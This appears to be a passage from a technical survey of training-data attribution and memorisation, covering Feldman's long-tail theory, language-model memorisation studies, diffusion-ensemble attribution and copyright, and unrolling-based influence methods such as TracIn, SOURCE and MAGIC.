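If we draw $n = 50{,}000$ examples from 50,000 points whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common point has frequency proportional to $1/i$), about 17% of the examples will be points that appear only once in the sample. Each of these that the classifier doesn't fit adds about $0.47/n$ to the error, which is five times the frequency of the rarest point. With ten equally common classes, fitting none of these single examples lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error in this problem is about 15%.

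The argument extends to wrong labels. A mislabelled example that is the only one of its kind looks the same as a correctly labelled rare case, so the classifier should fit it too, provided the given label is still the most probable. In a common subpopulation, the other examples show that the label is wrong, and memorising it can do harm.

The result assumes that the other data do not reveal the rare labels and that subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$ together make up a substantial share of the data. Otherwise $\tau_1$ or the number of unfitted examples is negligible. Feldman finds some support in differentially private training, which formally limits the effect of any one example. It reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the same model without privacy, and 82.7% compared with 92.8% on SVHN, a harder set of photographed house numbers. Private training also adds noise,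 though, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole drop. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists supporting experiments on images and text but describes it as unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of their features.

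### Thousands of networks on random subsets

Measuring memorisation directly from its definition takes about five million training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by training each network on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so they could use the same networks for all examples. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks were trained with any given example and 600 without it. The results probably slightly overstate the effect of removing an example from the full dataset, because a subset 30% smaller contains fewer similar examples that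 can make up for the missing one.

About 32% of the ImageNet examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. They were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6 points. So the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

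Feldman and Zhang then looked for training examples that strongly affected predictions on test examples of the same class. They listed the pairs in which the training example had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test example by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test examples in only one pair |
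|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test examples depended strongly on just one training example, as the long-tail account predicts. To check the CIFAR-100 pairs, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training examples in these pairs and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test images in the pairs. The drop on those 888 images accounts for almost the entire loss, so the removed images had helped the model classify their partners and hardly any other test images. Where the effect exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from one series of photographs. More than 80% of the effects were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar without coming from the same series.

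To reduce computation, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its features, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training examples with memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The features already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. Attribution methods that hold the features fixed, like the last-layer method of Yeh and colleagues, would therefore miss nearly all of this memorisation.

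### Language models

For text, the usual measure is counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines it as how much better, on average, models perform on a passage when their random training subset includes it than when it doesn't. Measuring this directly would take thousands of pretraining runs, which is impractical, so researchers use approximations. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models from a random split of the corpus gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the loss on unseen strings of similar frequency in place of a model trained without the passage.

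In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead randomised how often texts appeared in the training data. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The inserted text made up at most 0.08% of the corpus. Comparing texts with different numbers of copies gives the average effect of a copy without retraining the model for each text.

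When Wei and colleagues inserted test sets into a corpus of 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of them. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of it could infer missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. The models memorised the same texts less on nearly all tasks when the corpus had 500 billion tokens. The larger model memorised more than the smaller one at every number of copies.

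They call the effect of the larger corpus dilution. The longer run had both more other text and more training steps between the copies, and either or both could have caused the effect. Timing matters. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of a run, the final model did not memorise them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

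Deleting a memorised text from the training data does not always stop a retrained model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected every 50-token document opening that a model could complete word for word from its first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598. They deleted all exact copies of these sequences from the data and trained again from scratch, and the new models still completed up to 40% of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test with 1,000 sequences and a model of the OLMo 2 family, which still completed more than 60% of them.

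Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, so deleting the exact string had removed only one of several sources of the same text. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the sequences survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

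### Generators with removable parts

The same question applies to image generators when an output copies no training image. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, using a network trained to predict the noise in noisy images. To find out whether any single image mattered for an output, one would have to retrain the generator without each image in turn. Dai and Gifford avoid this retraining in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Nature Communications, August 2026) by building the generator from parts that they can delete.

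A diffusion ensemble consists of several diffusion models trained independently on overlapping subsets of the data. At every step of generation, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove a training image's influence, one drops every model trained on it and generates again from the same noise. The image then has no influence on the output, because none of the remaining models trained on it.

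The subsets must overlap so that removing one image never removes another completely. If there are four members and each image goes to two of them, there are six different pairs, so six images can each have their own. If image A goes to members 1 and 2 and image B to members 1 and 3, dropping members 1 and 2 erases A but leaves B in member 3. The number of combinations grows very fast as members are added. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), a preprint of the same work, describes ensembles that mostly have 22 members, each trained on about half the data, which allows 705,432 different combinations of 11 members.

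For each generated image, Dai and Gifford compute every version that results from removing one unit of training data, which can be a single image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original output to the version that differs most. A small radius means that no single removal changes the output much.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothes, objects, faces and art. They measured distance both by pixels and by OpenCLIP, a network that compares what images show. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly as a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles when distance is measured by pixels ($R^2=0.85$) and 59% when it is measured by OpenCLIP. The radius fell even though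 each radius is a maximum over all the units, so having more units should by itself push it up. The evidence on other distance measures was weaker at first, because the fall was not statistically significant on two of the preprint's five measures. The published paper reports significant falls on all four measures that it uses.

Several controls test other explanations:

- To check that the fall is not an artefact of dropping members, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on 256 and 1,024 MNIST digits, one for every possible removal plus the two full models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
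- One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They therefore divided MNIST into 96 units, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data at every size, and the radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 images.
- Models on small datasets usually process each image more often. The fall persisted when ensembles trained on 10,627 and 162,770 faces made the same number of passes through their data.

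The radius fell similarly in ensembles that generate images from text prompts or class labels. The significance tests give very strong evidence that the radius falls in all these comparisons, but they do not measure whether the remaining change is too small to matter.

A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible with continuous pixel values, so Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels and generated 3,731 images. In 14 of them, no removal changed a single pixel, while each of the other 3,717 changed under at least one removal. Dai and Gifford note that each removal took out a random group of about 316 training images, which is a stricter test than removing one. However, only two of the 20 ensemble members had trained on each group, so 18 remained after a removal, whereas a removal in the main experiments dropped about half of the ensemble.

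### How often the closest match is wrong

People often attribute a generated image to the training image that it most resembles. Dai and Gifford test such a match by removing its unit, generating again, and searching the original training set for the closest image to the new output. If the match is still the same, the resemblance did not require that image, and they count the attribution as wrong. With $p_1$ the share of matches that stay the same in this test, and $p_2$ the share that stay the same when they remove a random other unit, the false attribution rate is

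$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Dividing by $p_2$ corrects for changes unrelated to the matched image. If 60% of matches survive the removal of the matched unit and 80% survive the removal of a random one, the rate is 75%.

The rate rose with the size of the training set, and for ensembles trained on digits or clothes it rose at almost every increase in size. For example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all works by Campin changed the output substantially. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the output largely the same.

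The rate counts a match as correct only if the image was necessary for the resemblance. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph and the output resembles both, the model may still produce that output after either copy is removed, so a match to either one would count as false. The rate also includes every output, even those whose closest match is distant, so it doesn't show how often a near-exact copy has some other cause.

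### From "no single removal matters" to "unattributable"

Dai and Gifford call an output unattributable if no single removal changes it. Their experiments don't support the much stronger claim in Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that an output would stay the same without an artist's work even if it looked exactly like that work. Dai and Gifford cite an earlier study in which generators trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. Their power law describes averages, which a few outputs with a large radius hardly affect.

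An output that persists when any single source is removed may still depend on a small group of interchangeable sources. Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy explains their results. They conjecture that the training set contains many copies of each feature that matters to the model, so removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. Their experiments do not settle this because they never remove chosen combinations of units, a limitation the preprint acknowledges. The control with fixed proportions did remove groups of images, but a random 1% of the data will rarely contain every source of a given feature. Removing an artist's complete works comes closer but leaves imitations and images of the works under other names.

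In the deletion experiments of Liu and colleagues, the surviving completions mostly required a limited set of similar texts, but no exact string. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources?*, the image licensing specialist Paul Melcher makes the corresponding point about pictures, that the method removes a file but the work survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions.

Unlike a single network trained on all the data, the ensemble probably discourages copying, because it averages each member that has memorised an image with another that never trained on it. Dropping half of the members also changes the output for reasons unrelated to the removed image. A small radius is therefore more convincing, but a large radius on a small dataset does not prove that any one image mattered. Part of the fall in radius may occur because members agree more with each other as their subsets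 grow. The control with ordinary diffusion models avoids both problems but stops at 1,024 digits. Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble here, so applying the conclusion to them is an extrapolation. Ensembles on small datasets also produced blurrier images than ordinary models, though overall quality was comparable.

Dai and Gifford limit their claim to single images, people and artists. They accept that attribution to larger groups is possible and useful, and note that researchers usually evaluate attribution methods by removing large amounts of data. A method can therefore do well in such tests even if no single removal has a visible effect. They also point out that one could always correctly attribute an output to the whole training set. Whether some grouping between a single artist and the whole set would work is an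 open question. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the extension to large language models as open too.

### The argument over copyright

A copyright claimant usually has to show that the other side had access to the work. Dai and Gifford argue that an unattributable output ostensibly refutes access, and they cite a guide to clean-room procedures, in which people who have never seen the original write their own version. The comparison is imperfect because the full ensemble, which produced the output, had the work in its training data, unlike the reduced ensemble.

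They also describe how to obtain such outputs deliberately, by generating images until one has a small enough radius. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs are not derivative. Melcher objects that this makes scale a legal defence, available only to companies that have collected enough material. Dai similarly told the artist and columnist Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if training is itself infringement, more infringement makes the output less infringing. Dai added that a model could not exist if every artist withdrew, so the result does not simply clear the companies. Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained the model, regardless of any particular output.

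In MIT's account, the law professor James Grimmelmann concludes that reliable attribution would have helped courts tell whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. If attribution fails for the models that matter, he says, courts will need other ways to assess copying. Melcher advises creators to rely less on side-by-side comparisons and more on evidence that generated images have damaged their market. US judges disagree about the market-damage argument. In June 2025 one judge rejected it in a case against Anthropic. Two days later, in a case against Meta, another wrote that it would often be decisive, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not provided the evidence to support it.

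## How an example's effect travels through the steps of training

The influence function describes how a minimum moves when an example's weight changes, but neural networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum. Their final parameters result from a finite number of training steps, and we can find how an example's weight affects those parameters by differentiating through the steps. This calculation is called unrolling.

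### A recursion for the parameters

Full-batch gradient descent starts from fixed parameters $\theta_0$ and repeats one update with step size $\eta$. Write $\ell_k(\theta)$ for the loss on example $k$, and add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of it to the empirical risk, as in the derivation of the influence function. The update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big[\nabla L(\theta_t)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)\big].$$

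Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. Since $\theta_t$ itself depends on $\varepsilon$, differentiating both sides gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t),\qquad r_0=0,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the empirical risk at $\theta_t$. The last term is a fresh push from the example. The first term carries over the pushes from all earlier steps, reshaped by the curvature. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies an old push by $1-\eta h$. Old pushes therefore fade quickly in steep directions, persist in flat ones, and grow where the curvature is negative.

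If the Hessian and the example's gradient stay constant, the pushes form a geometric series:

$$r_T=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^j\,\nabla\ell_k=-H^{-1}\big(I-(I-\eta H)^T\big)\nabla\ell_k .$$

When every eigenvalue of $H$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$, the power $(I-\eta H)^T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, and $r_T$ tends to the influence function, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$.

For the three points from before, using half the squared error as the loss gives $H=14/3$. With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the example's effect from earlier steps by $1-\eta H\approx 0.533$, so the derivative reaches 47% of its limit after one step and 96% after five.

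In a real run the gradient changes too. If the slope starts at 0, the model's first predictions miss (3, 6) by a wide margin, so that example's early gradients are much larger than its gradients near the minimum. With the actual gradients, the recursion gives an estimated slope change of −0.419 after five steps when (3, 6) is removed, compared with −0.230 at the minimum. The exact changes are −0.974 after five steps and −0.643 at the minimum. A model whose training stops early can therefore depend more on an example than a fully trained one does.

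### Early stopping and damping

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the closed formula multiplies the gradient by $(1-(1-\eta h)^T)/h$. In high-curvature directions this factor is close to $1/h$, as in the influence function. In very flat directions it is close to $\eta T$, because $T$ steps are too few for the parameters to move further.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, points out that the factor multiplying an example's gradient after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, in a direction of curvature $h$, behaves much like the damped factor $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$. For 1,000 steps of size 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.01. At a curvature of 0.001, the influence function then multiplies the gradient by 1,000, the formula for 1,000 steps by 95, and the damped factor by 91. Koh and Liang used damping to deal with negative curvature, and unrolling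 gives a second reason to use it, which is that it accounts for the limited length of training.

Most networks train on small random batches, so an example pushes the parameters only at the steps whose batch contains it. With batches of $b$ examples, the derivative with respect to its weight is

$$\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial w_k}=-\sum_{t:\,k\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t),$$

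where $H_t$ is now the Hessian of the loss on batch $B_t$. Hara and colleagues proposed this calculation in 2019 as SGD-influence. It requires the parameters from every step, and the largest model that Bae and colleagues knew of with an exact version had 300,000 parameters. Cheaper methods simplify the product of matrices.

### TracIn

The simplest choice is to leave the product out. TracIn, the method in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, also takes the gradient of the measurement at the step where the example appears instead of at the end:

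$$\text{TracIn}(k)=\sum_{t:\,k\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\phi(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t).$$

If $\phi$ is the loss on a query, each term estimates how much the example's contribution to the update lowered that loss at that step. The sum of the scores over all examples approximates the total fall in the query's loss during training. A practical version uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every training step.

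The estimate for a single step is good. On a small network for handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. TracIn also works well for finding wrong labels. In CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed, the top fifth of a ranking by self-influence contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points found less than half of them in the top fifth of their rankings. All three methods used only the last layer.

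However, TracIn divides a change that occurred during training among the training examples, which is a different task from predicting the result of retraining. Two copies of an image both receive credit, even if removing only one would change nothing. The TracIn paper presents this as an advantage.

Leaving out the curvature has the drawback that an example's credit can keep growing after the predictor has stopped changing. At the minimum, (3, 6) still pushes the slope up by 0.107 at every step, and the other two points push it down by the same total. Over 100 extra steps, the credit to (3, 6) for its effect on the slope therefore grows by 10.7, although the slope stays at 1.643. In the full recursion, the factor of 0.533 shrinks the old pushes at each step, so the derivative settles.

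### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues keep the curvature but average it. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the mean Hessian $\bar H$, the example's mean gradient $\bar g$ and the mean step size $\bar\eta$ as constant within each. The closed formula then applies segment by segment. A segment of $K$ steps adds

$$-\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g$$

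to the derivative and multiplies everything from earlier segments by $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, an approximation to $(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K$.

SOURCE needs only a handful of checkpoints. In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six, in three segments, and approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which builds it from small matrices for each layer. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation. It treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as independent, although they are correlated in a real run.

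### The linear datamodelling score

To compare such methods, researchers usually report the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and retrained results that also served to test TRAK. A method that estimates derivatives predicts that, after the removal of a subset $S$, the measurement will be

$$\hat f(S)=f(\mathbf 1)-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i},$$

where $f(\mathbf 1)$ is the measurement with all the data. A perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1 and a random one about 0, and the reported figure is usually an average over queries.

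The score depends on how much data is removed and how randomness in training is handled. Bae and colleagues removed half of the data and averaged at least five retrained models per subset to reduce the noise from that randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom mostly removed 1% and fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data. Scores from the two designs are not comparable.

When each method used a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and a similarity search on every task that Bae and colleagues tried. With scores averaged over ten models, it still led on every task except CIFAR-10. It did especially well on networks trained for three passes through partly corrupted data and on networks trained on two datasets in turn, the cases where the assumption that training has reached a minimum fails most clearly.

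### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

The forward recursion requires a separate vector of $p$ numbers for every training example. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids this by working backwards from the query. For plain gradient steps, it starts from $a_T=\nabla\phi(\theta_T)$ and computes

$$a_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,a_{t+1}.$$

The vector $a_t$ measures how sensitive the final measurement is to the parameters at step $t$. Each step adds $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}a_{t+1}^\top\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)$ to the derivative for each example $k$ in the batch. A single backward pass therefore gives the exact $\partial f/\partial w_k$ for all the training examples. For optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, the backward pass also differentiates through those averages.

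The backward pass uses the parameters in reverse order, so they must be saved or recomputed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that differentiating the whole run with standard software would take terabytes of storage even for a toy model of handwritten digits. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and re-runs training to recover the others. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could save every hundredth state, repeat the last hundred steps while saving every tenth, and then repeat the last ten while saving all of them. After working back through those ten, it deletes them and recovers the ten before. This takes roughly 30 saved states at a time and four times the training steps, and it works only if each re-run reproduces the original exactly.

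In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training for each query. For one query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single GPU, while TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for those two methods hardly grows with the number of queries, so they need less computation than MAGIC when there are many.

### Why training has to be smooth

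Even an exact derivative can be useless for predicting removals. It describes a tiny change in an example's weight, while removal takes the weight all the way from 1 to 0. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often give infinite derivatives. They therefore test a routine by training three times, with the weights shifted by 0, $h$ and $2h$ in some direction $v$, and computing

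$$\frac{\big|f(w+2hv)-2f(w+hv)+f(w)\big|}{h^2}.$$

The result is small if the second shift changes the measurement by about as much as the first. If it is large, one has to modify the training routine. Ilyas and Engstrom report that training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting model as the starting point often suffices. The scores then leave out any effect the examples had during those steps.

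When training was smooth, MAGIC's predictions were very accurate. For an image network on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. Part of the gap comes from the test, which fixes the randomness of one run, while TRAK estimates an average over runs.

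The accuracy falls as more data is removed, because $f$ curves away from its tangent. In a later test on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that the LDS of the exact derivatives fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model during fine-tuning, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both levels.

### Many queries at once

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for large sets of queries. The backward pass is linear in its starting vector, so starting it from a combination of several queries' gradients gives the same combination of their derivatives. A limited number of passes can therefore sample the whole table of derivatives, which has one row per query and one column per training example. A forward pass after each backward pass provides the information needed to estimate every row.

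MAGE and SPELL are two proposed methods for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the table, and SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS. With 500 queries and 100 backward passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE reproduced the table with a relative error of 0.16 and had an LDS of 0.34, while SPELL had an error of 0.78 and an LDS of 0.45. The two measures rank the methods differently because queries with large derivatives dominate the error, while the LDS gives every query equal weight.

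On the small language model, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100. With 100 passes, it does a fifth of the work and keeps about half of the accuracy that 500 separate passes would give. Running the exact method on 100 of the queries and estimating the rest from those gave a lower LDS of 0.41.

The method in Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) doesn't require the queries to be chosen in advance. It repeats training with the example weights shifted in random directions and tracks several orders of derivatives along each direction. It stores the results and combines them later for any query and any small set of removed examples. The higher derivatives can capture some of the curvature of $f$ that a linear approximation leaves out. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, but halving it takes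 about four times the computation and storage. So far he has checked this assumption only in a few experiments on microgpt, a minimal language model.

### Long training runs

Most of the successes above involve short runs or fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic. The test problems required the models to add and then multiply, an order that never occurred in the training data.

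For a model with 86 million parameters, the backward vector $a_t$ grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, which exceeds the largest number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Negative curvature can cause such growth because it makes the factor $1-\eta h$ greater than 1.

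Limiting the length of $a_t$ during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, and with only 12 retrained models each, neither was clearly different from zero. Changing the optimiser to make training smoother did not solve the problem either. With strong damping, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, while the original solved 189.

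Attribution worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for 100 more steps from each, and estimated the effects of examples over only those steps. They then removed 1% of the new data at a time and retrained from the checkpoint, 48 times per window.

| Stage of learning | Test problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Spread of loss changes on removal, relative to the loss |
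|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 89 | 1.14% |
| Skill present | 174 | 1.11% |

The median LDS was 0.86 in the window where the skill first appeared and at least 0.99 in the other three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, without unrolling, gave scores near zero in the windows where it was tested. For a model with 86 million parameters, the LDS over a 400-step window was −0.08. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so the experiment can't separate the effect of window length from that of batch size.

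Even accurate scores applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of text were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall.

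### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trace the errors of unrolling to three sources. The formula may not match the actual training procedure, the first-order approximation may be poor, and the hardware introduces small numerical differences. They compared unrolling's predictions with what happened when they dropped an example from a single training step and repeated the rest of the run.

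The most important mismatch was the optimiser. Many attribution formulas assume plain gradient steps, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Dropping an example changes both the average and the divisor, and these changes carry into later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for these changes. The table gives both formulas' rank correlations with the measured effects.

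| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When the estimate assumed the same optimiser as the training run, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example appeared. Near the end of a run, the ranking of examples within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate tested. MAGIC avoids optimiser mismatch by differentiating the actual updates, but it uses the same first-order approximation. Its failure on longer windows fits this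 pattern.

The number of steps ahead that such scores cover matters because many people use them to choose training data. On handwritten digits, Deng and colleagues selected examples by their predicted effect some steps ahead. Looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and looking 25 steps ahead worked best at 0.0001.

### Training in stages

Language models usually train in stages, for example on web text first and then on instructions, so the final parameters are not close to the minimum of any single empirical risk. To apply influence functions or TRAK to such a model, Bae and colleagues had to merge the datasets from the two stages, which discards the order of the stages.

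Unrolling accounts for the order in which examples appear in training. An example that appears only in the first stage directly changes the parameters only there, and the second stage multiplies that change by $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H_2}$, where $\bar H_2$ is the mean Hessian on the second dataset. Later training therefore mainly erases changes along directions that its own data strongly constrain. If $\bar\eta K=50$, only 0.7% of a change survives along a direction with curvature 0.1, but 95% survives along one with curvature 0.001.

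This suggests that late data should often have a larger effect on the final model, and some experiments support this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text meant to make them more or less aligned. At the end of pretraining, the text had changed the models' behaviour more when it appeared only in the last 9% or the last 1% of the run than when it appeared throughout.

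Early data can still have effects that become visible only later. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained some models on data whose misaligned share fell from 80% to 5%. At the end of pretraining, these models behaved better than models trained in the reverse order. But fine-tuning helped them less, and they ended up close to models that had seen a high share of misaligned data throughout. The measured effect of a pretraining example can therefore differ before and after fine-tuning.

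Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence on the first stage. In 800 steps of arithmetic training, a model pretrained on code learned to solve 130 of the 200 problems, while one pretrained on web text learned to solve 26. Their scores for windows within the arithmetic stage were almost perfect, with an LDS above 0.99. But scores for a window that starts from a checkpoint attribute no effect to the data used to train that checkpoint, so they could not explain why the code-pretrained model learned more.

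### When the model generates its own data

In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own behaviour. It acts or writes answers, receives rewards, updates its parameters, and repeats. Removing one example from an early round changes the model and therefore the examples it produces afterwards. A weight vector over a fixed list of examples can't describe the full effect of the removal, because the later examples change too.

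Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by applying TracIn within a single round, where the data are fixed. In a simple navigation game, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong estimates of how much better the chosen action was than the average action. Many of these estimates had the wrong sign, so they encouraged a poor move or discouraged a good one.

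Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the recursion across rounds by adding a second term:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+B_t\,r_{\text{start}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{start}}$ is the derivative of the parameters at the start of the current round, when the model generates its data. The matrix $B_t$ describes how a change in those parameters alters the update by affecting how likely each action is.

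Liu and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated walking robots, retraining with some records removed and letting the model generate new data afterwards. The formula's LDS was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out $B_t$ made almost no difference. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the altered model had one chance to produce different data. They leave open when this second path becomes important.

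They also show why looking at one round can mislead. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records seemed harmful in the short term but improved the model over several rounds. When they used the longer-range scores without $B_t$ to discard harmful records, models on six tasks needed 42.8% less new experience on average to reach the same performance. The scores evidently improved the choice of training data, even though an LDS of around 0.2 is far too low to predict the effect of a particular removal.

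## Random training runs and minima that are not unique

A neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit its training set equally well. The initial parameters and the order of the data, both normally random, determine which setting a run reaches. So if we train once with an example and once without it, the two models differ partly because of the example and partly by chance.

### Many minima for one dataset

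Some of these settings define the same predictor. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes $\theta$ but none of the predictions. Ten distinct hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same predictions.

Some parameter settings give the same predictions on the training set but different ones elsewhere. Take a linear model that predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and one training example with input (1, 0) and label 1. Every setting with $\theta_1=1$ has zero loss, whatever $\theta_2$ is. The gradient of the example's loss has no component along $\theta_2$, so gradient descent leaves $\theta_2$ at its initial value. If that value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the predictions at (1, 1) have mean 1 and variance 1 across runs, even though every run fits the training example perfectly.

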